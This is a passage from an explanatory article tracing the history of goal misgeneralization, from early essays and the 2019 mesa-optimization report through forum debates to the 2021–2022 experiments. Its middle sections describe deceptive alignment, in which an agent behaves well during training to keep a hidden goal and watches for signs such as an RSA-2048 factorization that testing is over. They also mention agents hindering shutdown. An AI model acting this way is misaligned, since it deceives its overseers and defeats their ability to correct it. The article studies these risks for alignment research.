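# The 2022 goal misgeneralization papers and the forum writing on inner alignment that preceded them

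## The failure and the 2019 report that described it

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in machine learning in which a trained system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one its designers trained it for. Two 2022 papers made the phrase a standard research term. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July, reported experiments with game-playing agents. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company DeepMind, followed in October with more examples and a definition that covers any learning system. Parts of the idea go back to online essays from 2016, and its fullest early statement is a theoretical report from June 2019.

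### A coin at the end of the level

The usual example is a video game. Designers train an agent, a program that chooses actions, by reinforcement learning. The agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the agent to increase the reward. In this game the reward comes from touching a coin, which lies at the far right-hand end of every training level. The agent gets very good at this. When the designers then put the coin somewhere else, the agent jumps and dodges as well as before, but runs past the coin to the right-hand end. In training, "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward, and the agent had learned to go right.

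An agent that fell into the first pit of the new level would have failed in a different way. Langosco and colleagues call that a capability generalization failure, in which the agent no longer does anything sensible. They distinguish the two kinds of failure because an agent that capably pursues a wrong goal can reach far worse states than an incapable agent would reach by accident.

The reward matches what the designers wanted, since the agent receives it only for reaching the coin. Langosco and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralization from reward misspecification by how the agent scores on the reward that trained it. An agent with a misspecified reward scores well while doing something the designers never intended, whereas an agent that has misgeneralized scores badly. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that a single system can have both problems, when the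 designers write an imperfect reward and the agent then generalizes badly even from that. The coin reward is arguably not a full specification either, because in training it never separates the coin from the end of the level. Shah and colleagues largely accept this point. They describe the feedback as correct but underspecified, since several goals fit it equally well on the training data.

Situations that differ from those in training are called out-of-distribution. A proxy is something that correlates with the intended goal in training but may stop doing so later, as the right-hand end of the level does here. The behavioral objective is the goal that best describes what a system does, whether or not anything inside the system represents that goal. In 2020 and 2021, researchers called the failure in this example an objective robustness failure, a name that "goal misgeneralization" then replaced.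 The meaning has been stable since, and *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) still defines the failure by a proxy goal that calls for behavior similar to the intended goal's in training but different after deployment.

### Optimizers that training produces

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) approached this differently in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (RFLO), asking what follows if a trained model is itself an optimizer. The report is dated 11 June 2019. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, supported the research. The same material appeared as *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a sequence of five posts on the Alignment Forum, a public discussion site for alignment researchers. Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah and others gave feedback on drafts. Shah later became the first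 author of the DeepMind paper.

RFLO's argument depends on a strict definition of an optimizer: a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Behavior alone does not show whether a system meets this definition. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because the search was done by the human who designed it. On this view, most neural networks of 2019 were not optimizers either.

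Training is an optimizer by this definition, because it searches a network's possible settings for ones that do well. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimizer, and the reward or loss it optimizes is the base objective. If the network that training finds also runs a search, they call it a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word that they give as the opposite of "meta". The goal of the network's search is the mesa-objective. It is whatever goal happened to produce good scores in training, and no programmer writes it. They describe the mesa-optimizer as the network itself, running a certain kind of algorithm, and warn against picturing a little agent hiding inside the network.

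The problem of outer alignment is to make the base objective match what the designers want. The problem of inner alignment, in RFLO's strict sense, is to make the mesa-objective match the base objective. Later writers also use "inner alignment" loosely to mean avoiding goal misgeneralization of any kind, whether or not the model runs a search internally, and this looser use causes much of the later confusion over terms.

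It is not obvious why training would produce a mesa-optimizer that nobody asked for. RFLO's main answer is variety in the task, and it comes with a small model. The model measures optimization power in bits, where each bit halves the set of candidates. Suppose training has $P$ bits to spend on an environment with $N$ kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy, or rule for choosing actions. Finding a network that can do $x$ bits of search for itself costs $f(x)$ bits. Training must spread the remaining $P - f(x)$ over all $N$ situations, while the network can apply its own $x$ bits in full to whichever situation it meets. Training that gets the most effort onto each situation therefore selects

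$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

If $f$ is smooth and convex, the best $x$ satisfies $f'(x) = N$, so a more varied environment justifies more built-in search. If $f(x) = x^2$, the best $x$ is $N/2$, provided $P$ is large enough to allow it. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable simplifications. It assumes that nothing learned about one situation helps in another, and that the optimization power needed to find a search algorithm does not depend on $N$.

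Their other main argument is that training tends to favor models with short descriptions, and a search procedure can be a short description of many behaviors. For example, a program that solves mazes is shorter than turn-by-turn directions through one huge maze, so a strong enough bias toward short programs might produce a general maze-solver even if training used only one maze. Memory that carries over between steps should also make learned search more likely. So might tasks that involve predicting people, since a model that can reason about how humans pursue goals has much of what it would need to pursue its own.

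Other factors make mesa-optimizers less likely. Developers used far more computation to train a model than to run it, which favors ready-made rules of thumb over search at run time. Narrow tasks and penalties on running time should have the same effect. RFLO does not estimate whether these factors outweigh the ones that favor mesa-optimizers.

### Agreement in training, divergence later

Suppose a mesa-optimizer does appear. Training has no direct way to set its goal, and RFLO puts the reason in one line:

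$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\right], \quad \text{where } \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\right].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $\pi_\theta$ for the policy that results from them. The mesa-optimizer chooses its policy using the mesa-objective, $O_{\text{mesa}}$. Training scores that policy only by the base objective, $O_{\text{base}}$, so any mesa-objective that leads to good behavior on the training data will score well. Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the base objective on past data but not across the situations it may meet later, and robustly aligned if the agreement holds everywhere.

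The 2019 report illustrates the failure with mazes in which every door is red. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door, which on these mazes is the same function as a reward of 1 for reaching something red. If the agent is then put in mazes with blue doors and with red objects that are not doors, it may go reliably to the doors or just as reliably to the red objects. A footnote adds that it may also fail to generalize at all. The example therefore covers all three outcomes that the 2022 papers distinguish, and the report identifies the dangerous one, in which the system's "capabilities might generalize while its objective does not." The coin game has the same structure, with position in place of color.

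The report then sorts pseudo-alignment by cause. In proxy alignment, the mesa-optimizer pursues something that is causally tied to the base objective in training. For example, a cleaning robot might have the goal of sweeping dusty floors as many times as possible. This cleans the floors as a side effect, until the robot finds that it can scatter the dust and sweep again. Or its goal might be to fill its vacuum cleaner with dust. Cleaning the floor is a good way to do that in training, but once deployed the robot may find that vacuuming the soil in a potted plant works better. RFLO represents the general form of proxy alignment with a causal diagram in which some factor raises both the base objective and the mesa-objective during training.

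In approximate alignment, the network cannot represent the base objective exactly, and the error shows up in unfamiliar situations. In suboptimality alignment, a mistake keeps the behavior good. A robot whose goal is to minimize the amount of stuff in existence will clean a room diligently as long as it falsely believes that cleaning destroys dirt, and will behave worse once it learns otherwise.

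RFLO gives several reasons to expect pseudo-alignment to be common among mesa-optimizers. Many objectives fit any limited set of training data, and most of them are wrong. Even data that could in principle separate two goals may not do so in practice. For example, a model might be rewarded when a lamp lights, which happens ten seconds after someone presses a button and at no other time. The delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp. But a model that maximizes button presses and a model that maximizes lamplight both press the button as often as they can, so training can't distinguish them by their behavior. Pursuing a proxy directly also takes less computation, because the model need not work out how the proxy affects the base objective each time it acts. And since there are many more wrong objectives than right ones, some of the wrong ones will probably be simpler than the right one.

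More varied training might eventually remove these gaps, and Hubinger and colleagues discuss deliberately choosing environments in which proxies fail. The case they worry about most is deceptive alignment. A capable mesa-optimizer might learn to model the base objective and the way low scores lead to changes in its parameters, while its own goal stays the same. It would then behave well in training to preserve that goal.

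The 2019 report illustrates this with a three-by-three grid. The base objective is to reach corner A, the mesa-objective is to reach corner B, and there are five episodes. Training can alter the agent after each of the first two episodes, and then its parameters stay fixed. If the agent goes to B in the first episode, training changes its goal to A, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two episodes, it keeps its goal and can go to B in the other three. An agent that knows all this and counts visits to B over all five episodes therefore does best by going to A until training ends.

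RFLO sets three conditions for deceptive alignment. The mesa-objective must extend across parameter updates, the model must have some grasp of what training selects for, and it must expect the threat of modification to end at some point. The report left open whether training would ever produce all three together. If it did, ordinary testing would be poor protection, because the model would be looking for evidence that testing was over. RFLO lists a factorization of RSA-2048, a very large number used in cryptography challenges, as one example of such evidence. The factorization would be too hard to compute during training, so seeing it would indicate a later date.

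Deceptive alignment and the coin agent's failure both fit the definition of goal misgeneralization, but the coin agent shows no sign of knowing that anyone wanted the coin. Its failure is weak evidence for deception, which requires the three further conditions.

### What the report left untested

Hubinger and colleagues explain that RFLO contains no experiments because they expected mesa-optimization mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019, so a demonstration would have needed an artificial setup built to force the result. They also doubted that anyone could check the outcome, since researchers could read little of what went on inside a network and no precise general definition of "optimizer" existed. They call the work "still only speculative" in the conclusion, and state in the introduction that the machine learning systems of the day did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers.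 The nearest cases they cite are networks from 2016 whose developers claimed that the networks had learned their own learning procedures.

RFLO's restriction to optimizers matters as much as its lack of experiments. A maze agent that heads for red things by reflex would go wrong among blue doors just as a planning agent would, but it falls outside RFLO's definitions because it has no mesa-objective. A footnote acknowledges that it was unclear whether a system needs internal search to pursue a coherent goal, or whether search is enough to guarantee one. RFLO describes the failure clearly, but only for a class of systems that nobody could identify at the time. The 2022 papers drop the requirement that the system be an optimizer.

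### Humans, evolution and the essays of 2016

Human evolution did seem to fit as an existing case, and RFLO uses it throughout. Natural selection favors organisms that pass on their genes. It produced human brains, which plan and search, but people plan for things like food, love, company and avoiding pain. In the ancestral environment, those goals went along with having descendants. In a changed environment, people can pursue them without having descendants, and many decide to have no children. In RFLO's terms, evolution is the base optimizer and brains are mesa-optimizers with objectives of their own.

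The analogy also supports the argument that proxies take little computation. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. Because stubbing a toe hurts, children try to avoid it without doing that calculation.

Hubinger and colleagues write in a footnote that they do not expect the comparison with evolution to survive close scrutiny. They offer it as an illustration and, to some extent, as proof that such a thing can happen. They also note that evolution shapes the brain only indirectly, through DNA, which forces a compressed design, while deep learning sets each parameter of the network directly. Langosco and colleagues use the same analogy without making any claim about mesa-optimization. They note a precedent in a 2010 engineering journal paper, in which Singh and colleagues compared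 reward design to evolution and observed that agents with limited experience or computing power often earn more of the true reward when they train on a proxy.

Langosco and colleagues also name two online texts from 2016 as early public discussions of related concerns. One is *Optimization daemons*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital. They date it to March 2016 and credit it to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The entry describes how heavy optimization pressure can turn a system into an optimizer, as natural selection eventually produced human minds, and calls the new optimizer a "daemon" of the old process. Human goals at first correlated well with reproduction, but the correlation became unreliable after people began to share ideas and their abilities grew quickly.

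The entry proposes four conditions that designers of an advanced AI could rely on for safety, at least one of which should hold wherever optimization takes place. The optimization pressure could be too weak to create daemons, or the space of possible solutions too limited to contain one. Failing that, the AI could understand the problem well enough to avoid creating daemons, or could create only subsystems that share all its goals and safety properties.

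This is very close to mesa-optimization, and RFLO cites it. Hubinger and colleagues say they hope to replace the "daemon" framework, which they find potentially misleading and too influenced by its origin in talk about humans. The entry is less close to goal misgeneralization. It describes a goal that correlates with the target and later stops doing so, but it doesn't discuss a trained model in a new environment or distinguish lost competence from a changed goal. It is mainly about the danger of a powerful new optimizer emerging inside an AI. The idea was not entirely new in 2016. LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons* points to a similar one in a mailing-list message that Wei Dai wrote on 31 December 2003.

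The other text is Paul Christiano's blog post "What does the universal prior actually look like?", from November 2016. The universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior, is an idealized method of prediction. It considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives shorter programs more weight. Christiano claimed that some short programs describe whole universes with simple physics, in which intelligent life eventually evolves. Some civilizations there might work out that someone elsewhere uses the universal prior to make important decisions. They could then make their universe output correct predictions for a long time, so that their program gains weight, and change the output when a decision depends on it. A later forum post, *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, develops the argument and credits Christiano's post as its source. The claim is contested. One objection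 is that the inhabitants of such a universe could never find out which part of it anyone reads as output.

In Christiano's post, a predictor performs perfectly on all the evidence to date, for reasons of its own, and then stops doing so. This resembles deceptive alignment much more than the coin game, because the post is about a mathematical ideal that no computer can run and has no training environment in which a proxy happens to line up with a reward. RFLO cites the post only for the point that a search for the shortest program that solves a task might well turn up an optimizer. Yudkowsky's text is a closer precursor of the 2022 idea, while Christiano's belongs to a related line of thought.

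### Posts, preprints and papers

Researchers give these documents different weight depending on how they were published. A forum post goes up without prior review. Readers critique it afterwards in public comments, and the author can keep editing it. Moderators check a preprint on arXiv, the free server that most machine learning researchers use, for topic and basic form, but nobody referees its results. It gets a permanent identifier and dated versions, and citation databases index it. A workshop paper gets a light review for a small meeting, usually attached to a large conference. Many workshops publish no formal proceedings, so that authors can submit the same work elsewhere later. A full paper submitted to a conference such as ICML goes to several reviewers and may well be rejected. If accepted, it enters a permanent published volume, which counts in machine learning for about as much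 as a journal article does in other sciences. Authors can cite forum posts, and the ICML paper cites several, but they cite them less consistently than formal papers, so a result can be "first in the academic literature" even if forum readers had discussed it for years. RFLO is both a preprint and a forum sequence.

The table lists the main documents in order. Several forum posts appeared between RFLO and the 2022 papers. *2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019) treated robustness of goals and robustness of capabilities as two separate axes, and Evan Hubinger and Matthew Barnett proposed experiments. The first version of the ICML paper followed in 2021, as a preprint by Koch, Langosco, Pfau, Le and Sharkey.

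| Date | Document | Form |
|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | Yudkowsky, *Optimization daemons* | Entry on Arbital |
| November 2016 | Christiano, *What does the universal prior actually look like?* | Blog post |
| June 2019 | Hubinger and colleagues, RFLO | arXiv preprint and Alignment Forum sequence |
| 30 August 2019 | Mikulik, *2-D Robustness* | Alignment Forum post |
| 2019–2020 | Hubinger, *Towards an empirical investigation of inner alignment*; Barnett, *A simple environment for showing mesa misalignment* | Alignment Forum posts |
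| 2020 | Hubinger, *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* | Alignment Forum post |
| May 2021 | Koch and colleagues, *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* | arXiv preprint |
| June 2021 | Posts on objective robustness by members of the same team | Alignment Forum posts |
| 2021 | Workshop version of the preprint | Workshop paper |
| July 2022 | Langosco and colleagues, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* | Conference paper (ICML) |
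| October 2022 | Shah and colleagues, *Goal Misgeneralization* | arXiv preprint |
| January 2023 | Revised text of the ICML paper, with Laurent Orseau among the authors | arXiv version |

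## Forum posts of 2019 and 2020 that separated goals from capabilities and proposed experiments

On 30 August 2019 Vlad Mikulik, who co-wrote RFLO, published a short Alignment Forum post on the distinction between capabilities and goals. Mikulik credits the idea to joint work with Joar Skalse, Chris van Merwijk and Evan Hubinger, three of his four RFLO co-authors, and explains that it had helped them write the report but did not fit naturally into it. Over the next fourteen months, Hubinger and another forum writer, Matthew Barnett, designed experiments based on the distinction, argued over whether it required the idea of a mesa-optimizer, and named the failure.

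### Two axes in place of one

Researchers usually treat robustness as a single number, the drop in a system's score on the base objective when it leaves the training distribution. Suppose two agents each earn ten points per level in training and none in new levels, one because it gets stuck against a wall and the other because it runs skillfully to the wrong place. They are equally robust by the usual measure, but Mikulik proposes two axes, roughly "capabilities" and "alignment", which put them far apart.

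The skillful agent is the greater worry because it might hinder people who try to shut it down, if its abilities carry over that far. Mikulik matches the two outcomes to what Paul Christiano had earlier called benign and malign failures. On this view, robust capabilities help only to the extent that the goal is also robust, and designers of some systems might prefer an agent that is totally confused to one that competently pursues the wrong goal.

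Anyone can compute the single number, whereas Mikulik concedes that the two axes have no obvious measure yet and recommends them as an intuitive picture. A reader, William_S, suggested a way to measure the capabilities axis. Researchers would first apply inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behavior, to what the system does in the new situation. They would then train a fresh system until it did equally well on the inferred reward, and count the training steps. A higher count would suggest that the original system was more competent. The plan works only if an algorithm can correctly infer a goal from behavior, which other readers later disputed.

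### The maze and the green arrow

Hubinger (2019), in *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, lists five proposed experiments that came out of research at the AI company OpenAI, with Christiano as mentor. In one, researchers would let an agent see its own reward, then falsify the reading to find out whether the agent follows it. Another, "Objective unidentifiability", is the forerunner of the later demonstrations. Researchers would train an agent where several simple objectives explain the reward equally well, then test it where those objectives call for different behavior, looking for a proxy that the agent pursues competently. Hubinger told readers that they needed no permission to work on the proposals, but asked them in a footnote to "say that you got the idea from here" and to report their results.

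The post *Towards an empirical investigation of inner alignment*, from 23 September 2019, expands that entry into the experiment Hubinger most wanted someone to run. An agent learns to reach the end of small mazes in which a green arrow always marks the end. It is then tested in a larger maze with the arrow somewhere else. The agent might be unable to navigate the larger maze, it might go to the end as intended, or it might navigate well but go to the arrow. Under the post's definition, only the third outcome is a failure of inner alignment, because the agent's capabilities generalize but its objective does not.

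One reader who looked at the large maze was unsure whether the designer wanted the agent to reach the arrow or the exit. The training mazes are ambiguous to the agent in the same way.

Hubinger saw a risk of demonstrating something trivial. If an experimenter makes two rewards identical on the training data, nobody should be surprised when the agent follows the wrong one. He thought this observation already captured a good part of the problem, but he wanted an environment natural enough to show that the failure was not an artifact of the setup. A physics sandbox seemed the best candidate, with Minecraft or a simple grid as alternatives. The proxies in the environment also had to be obvious enough for researchers to test each one. These two requirements conflict, and Hubinger noted in a footnote that the same conflict is the real worry with very advanced systems, whose environments may contain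 too many proxies for anyone to check.

Hubinger predicted in the post that agents would favor proxies that are easy to optimize and simple to specify in terms of what the agent observes. He also expected failures like that of RFLO's sweeping robot to appear earlier, in simpler systems, because that robot cleans the floor as a side effect, without any planning. A robot whose goal is a full dustpan has to work out that cleaning the room well is the way to fill it.

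Hubinger proposed training with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, but thought the network would need to be able to learn some kind of internal search, since otherwise it would have no objective that could fail to generalize. Existing architectures might allow this by default or might need changes.

Hubinger mentioned in a footnote that Rohin Shah, then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, had recently drafted a similar proposal. Shah linked to it in a reply under the post and invited others to take it up, because there were no plans to work on it soon. Shah agreed with Hubinger's definition of the failure and the emphasis on having many possible proxies, but disagreed about the need for search. Shah argued that rules of thumb that look nothing like search can also generalize competently, and that an observer can still assign the system a goal by taking the intentional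 stance, which means describing a system by whatever goals best predict what it does.

Shah also doubted the larger maze. Shah thought a network with memory would probably navigate competently to one target or the other if only the arrow moved, but would more likely fail completely if the maze also grew. Shah wanted a more realistic setting, such as Minecraft, to convince machine learning researchers. Which wrong goals agents prefer mattered less to Shah, because there are so many that ordinary training would almost inevitably produce one. By September 2019, a leading author from each of two lines of work, RFLO and the later DeepMind paper, had independently drafted an experiment of this kind.

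### Keys and chests

Barnett responded to Hubinger's call within days. *A simple environment for showing mesa misalignment*, from 26 September 2019, describes a grid with walls, keys and chests. The agent picks up a key by stepping onto it and can carry any number of keys. A chest opens only if the agent steps onto it while holding a key, and opening it uses up both the chest and the key. The agent earns a reward for each chest it opens and nothing for keys.

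The ratio of keys to chests changes between training and testing. With $K$ keys and $C$ chests on the grid, the agent can open at most $\min(K, C)$ chests. If the training levels have 5 keys and 20 chests, keys are the bottleneck, and an agent that heads straight for the next key will nearly always run into a chest on the way, so "collect keys" earns almost the same reward as "open chests". If the test levels have 20 keys and 5 chests, 15 of the keys are useless, and an agent that still goes after every key wastes most of its time. Barnett compared this to the human appetite for calories, which were scarce when the appetite evolved and are now plentiful.

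Unlike Hubinger's arrow, keys are necessary for reward in both settings, so the agent's mistake is in how much it values them.

Barnett designed the experiment to distinguish this outcome from incompetence. The test maze would be much larger than any in training, so an agent that collected many keys there but opened few chests would be showing skill at navigation. Researchers would also write two comparison agents by hand, one that plays perfectly for keys and one that plays perfectly for chests, and see which the trained agent resembled more.

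The design might not have produced the failure. One commenter pointed out that an agent that sees the whole grid might easily learn to go to the nearest key and then the nearest chest, which also works well when keys are plentiful. An agent that sees only the five-by-five patch around it has to explore, and grabbing every visible key would serve it well in training. It would therefore be more likely to go wrong in the test, although it would probably still open any chest it happened to see.

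Another commenter thought the design was one of the best so far, but doubted that collecting keys would prove that the agent contained a mesa-optimizer if its policy was very simple. The commenter still wanted someone to build it, so that people would have "a concrete agent to disagree about". Someone else asked why mesa-optimization mattered here, since the danger comes from capabilities generalizing while the objective does not.

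### The argument that no internal search is needed

Barnett came to share that doubt. In *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, Barnett (2019) imagined a plain feedforward network, which has no memory and runs straight from input to output, playing keys and chests. The network could follow a wall until a key came into view and then step toward the key. It would not search over plans, yet it would hoard keys in the test levels. Barnett did not train such a network. Barnett also argued that humans do not meet RFLO's definition of an optimizer, because most human behavior does not come from an explicit search scored by an explicit objective. Barnett preferred the broader term "malign generalization", which came to Barnett from Hjalmar Wijk. A commenter noted that Wijk had traced the term to Christiano.

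An RFLO co-author replied, agreeing that the practical worry is broader than mesa-optimization and that the report's analysis could have taken a wider view. This co-author cared most about the claim that a system's own goals generally differ from the reward that selected it. Barnett's example does not contradict that claim, but dropping all talk of goals would lose it.

Another commenter defended the original idea with a story about three prisoners. Alice thinks about nothing but escape. Carol would walk through an open door but never plans to escape. Bob lives like Carol for twenty-three hours a day and spends the other hour working on an escape plan. A prison with five independent layers of security, each 90% reliable, holds Carol with probability $1 - 0.1^5$, or 99.999%, but Bob will eventually arrange for all five layers to fail together. A system that searches only some of the time can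 therefore be nearly as dangerous as one that does nothing else. Someone replied, agreeing with this but pointing out that the definition still matters for remedies, because a tool for finding an explicit objective inside a network might find nothing in a system like Bob.

Wei Dai asked for realistic examples of malign generalization without a mesa-optimizer. Barnett conceded that the post had not argued this adequately and gave about even odds of writing another one with examples. The follow-up post, *Malign generalization without internal search* (Barnett, January 2020), describes a "switch-case" agent, which repeatedly classifies its situation and runs the fixed routine for that class.

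Barnett's example is a modified version of *Lunar Lander*, a standard test game in which an agent fires thrusters to land a craft on a pad. Two flags mark the real pad, but in training the pad is also always red. The agent could learn to steer left if red ground is to the left, steer right if it is to the right, and descend evenly if it is directly below. Above a blue pad and a red crater, this agent would land neatly in the crater. Learning more about the world would not fix this, because the agent was already right about where the red ground was. In a later edit, Barnett admitted that a safe landing in a crater is not much of a catastrophe, and suggested imagining a vehicle that drives into the crater when it should be waiting for instructions.

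Three thruster rules are far from a dangerous AI, but Barnett replied that the routines could be arbitrarily powerful. One might prove theorems, and another might compute the fastest route to Paris. Some routines would contain searches, but the fault would still lie in the outer loop that chooses which routine to run.

Hubinger was not persuaded and replied that such an agent is an optimizer whose objective comes from a switch statement, and that it fits RFLO's framework well enough. Hubinger thought small examples such as the lander or the maze might show the failure without search, but that capabilities robust enough to pose a serious risk probably require optimization. Hubinger remained "pretty uncertain" about this.

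Barnett objected that one can invent an objective for anything. A calculator, for example, can be described as maximizing the probability of whatever its code outputs, but that description adds no information beyond the code itself. Barnett's practical concern was that tools for inspecting networks might rely on a network having a clean internal objective and fail when it has none. Hubinger thought a fixed switch statement would be easy enough to interpret, and worried more about agents whose objectives change in a feedback loop with their own optimization.

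The two sides disagreed less than the length of the exchange suggests. Hubinger granted that simple agents can fail this way without search, so the failure can be defined without mentioning search. They still disagreed about dangerous systems, which experiments on toy games could not settle. A summary for the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of alignment research that Shah edited, agreed with Barnett that powerful agents might run on heuristics, but noted that people with other intuitions had not found the post convincing.

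### How the failure got its name

By late 2020 forum writers were using "inner alignment" in both its strict and its loose sense, and Hubinger's own maze post had used the loose one. In early November they argued at length over whether many supposed inner alignment failures were really failures of outer alignment. Some held that the bad behavior would never have appeared if training had covered the right situations and fully succeeded, so the fault lay in the training setup. Others replied that outer alignment concerns only the objective function, and that counting the choice of training data as part of it would make nearly every failure in deployment an outer one. One of RFLO's authors conceded during the argument that its definitions were precise but covered only optimizers, and that people, including that author, had begun to use the terms more widely.

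On 9 November Hubinger (2020), in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, offered a fixed vocabulary, in a diagram whose arrows are implications:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{inner alignment} &\Rightarrow \text{objective robustness} \\
\text{outer alignment} \wedge \text{objective robustness} &\Rightarrow \text{intent alignment} \\
\text{intent alignment} \wedge \text{capability robustness} &\Rightarrow \text{alignment}
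\end{aligned}
$$

On the last line, alignment means that the agent takes no actions people would judge bad, dangerous or catastrophic. The other definitions rely on the behavioral objective, the goal that best describes what the agent does. An agent has capability robustness if it performs well on its behavioral objective in new situations. It has objective robustness if pursuing that objective flawlessly would be in line with the base objective, and intent alignment if doing so would be in line with what humans want. Inner alignment keeps its strict RFLO meaning.

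The agent that runs past the coin is good at reaching the right-hand end of new levels, so it has capability robustness, but it lacks objective robustness because the reward was for getting the coin. Whether it also lacks inner alignment depends on whether it runs a search internally, though the failure can be described without knowing this. Inner alignment implies objective robustness, but the reverse does not hold, because a model that does no search can be objective robust without being inner aligned. Deceptive alignment is an inner alignment problem if deception requires a mesa-optimizer, and a more general objective robustness problem if it does not.

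This gave Barnett much of what he had asked for. The loose definition from the maze post is now the definition of objective robustness, and inner alignment is one way to achieve it. The title of the 2021 preprint comes from the new term.

Readers found problems with the definitions. One pointed out that the definitions of intent alignment and outer alignment referred to each other, and Hubinger reworded them. Another described a robot whose only goal is to beat its owner at chess. A weak robot would just play good moves, while a far stronger one might drug the owner's tea, so whether the goal is aligned may depend on how powerful the agent is. A third imagined a well-intentioned AI researcher who builds a dangerous system by mistake, and could not see how the researcher lacked capability robustness.

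The *Alignment Newsletter* was also cautious in its summary of the post. It welcomed clearer definitions but expected performance to improve smoothly with more data and computing power, with no clear divide between capability robustness and objective robustness. It therefore preferred not to separate the two as sharply.

### Whether behavior alone can reveal a goal

The most basic objection to the scheme appeared in the comments on Mikulik's post, in 2021 or later. A reader asked for an example of a capability failure that was not also an objective failure. Someone suggested an image classifier that misclassifies a picture of a panda. The reader asked why this was not an objective failure if the classifier's objective was to classify pandas accurately.

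A commenter who had worked on robot planning offered a better example. Robots that plan by search often do badly on unfamiliar tasks because good plans are too hard to find. The designers wrote the reward, so they know what the robot is optimizing. But an outsider who sees only the robot's movements and assumes that it plans perfectly will infer a different reward that makes the clumsy movements look ideal.

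Suppose an agent's observed behavior $\pi$ comes from a planner $p$ that turns a reward function $R$ into behavior, so that $\pi = p(R)$. Someone who observes only $\pi$ knows neither $p$ nor $R$. A planner that always picks the best action for $R$ behaves exactly like one that always picks the worst action for $-R$, and a flawed planner with the intended reward can behave the same as a perfect planner with a different reward. The commenter cited a paper by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann for this kind of result. The reader concluded that if nobody can split a policy into planner and reward, two axes are no better than one.

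The commenter replied that the paper rules out the split only for someone who makes no further assumptions, and that people usually have more information than raw behavior. They routinely distinguish incompetence from bad intent in one another. With AI systems, researchers can run extra experiments, such as fine-tuning (a short round of further training) or changing the prompt. In the coin game, if a little training on levels with moved coins is enough to make the agent collect them, then it could already jump and dodge well enough, and the training changed its target. If it needs nearly as much training as a new agent would, the skill was probably missing.

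This reply seems right for simple games, where the few plausible goals call for visibly different behavior. But it assumes that a short round of training redirects existing skills and does not create new ones, which is harder to be sure of in a large model. William_S's proposed measure has a similar weakness, because its first step infers a reward from behavior alone. Using Barnett's hand-written comparison agents avoids some of the difficulty, because the candidate goals are specified in advance, but it cannot reveal a goal that nobody thought to include.

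The commenter argued for keeping two axes because capability failures will probably become less of a problem as systems grow, while alignment failures may get worse, so researchers need at least a rough idea of which kind they have.

### Whether anyone ran the experiments before 2021

Nobody seems to have published a run of either design before 2021, although the proposals had received some attention. The *Alignment Newsletter* led its issue of 7 October 2019 with the idea of building environments for studying inner alignment failures.

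The clearest evidence that no one had run these experiments earlier comes from the post that reported them. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021) stated that June that, to date, "there has not been an empirical demonstration of objective robustness failures". jbkjr is Jack Koch, first author of the 2021 preprint. The post credits Hubinger with the idea for its first maze experiment and Barnett with the keys-and-chests environment. Its maze reverses the roles in Hubinger's proposal, so that the object is the goal and the place where it always sat in training is the proxy. Hubinger, who added the post to the Alignment Forum as a moderator, did not mention any earlier run. Shah, who had drafted a similar proposal in 2019, commented that it was good to see that the experiments "have finally been run".

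## The 2021 objective robustness preprint and workshop paper

The people who finally ran the experiments met through AI Safety Camp, a program that puts people who want to try AI safety research into small teams. The 2021 camp ran online for four months and had six teams. The camp's summary of the projects lists Jack Koch, James Le and Jacob Pfau as members of the objective robustness team and Lauro Langosco as an external collaborator. Lee Sharkey, the resulting paper's fifth author, was on another team, which tried to visualize what neurons respond to in agents that play CoinRun, the game with the coin at the end of the level.

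Koch, Langosco and colleagues reported the results in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a preprint dated 28 May 2021. Two Alignment Forum posts followed on 23 June, one about the experiments and one about terminology. The paper was a poster at ICML's one-day workshop *Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning* on 23 July. The workshop's organizers list it with all five authors among 108 accepted papers, and note that the list does not constitute proceedings. ICML's page for the poster lists only Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey as authors.

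Koch and his co-authors give special thanks to Rohin Shah and Evan Hubinger, who had both drafted experiments of this kind in 2019, for guidance and feedback throughout the project. The preprint lists AI Safety Camp and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as funders, while the forum post lists the camp and Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization.

jbkjr and Langosco wrote that they hoped the examples would convince researchers in the broader machine learning community, especially those who study out-of-distribution robustness. They said the problem might already seem obvious to many readers of the Alignment Forum. They wanted to do for this failure what the *CoastRunners* example had done for badly specified rewards. In that example, an agent in a boat-racing game circled to collect points and never finished the race. Neel Nanda, an alignment researcher, commented that the *CoastRunners*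 clip had spread because it was short and funny, and advised the team to cut its own videos to a few seconds.

### What counted as a failure

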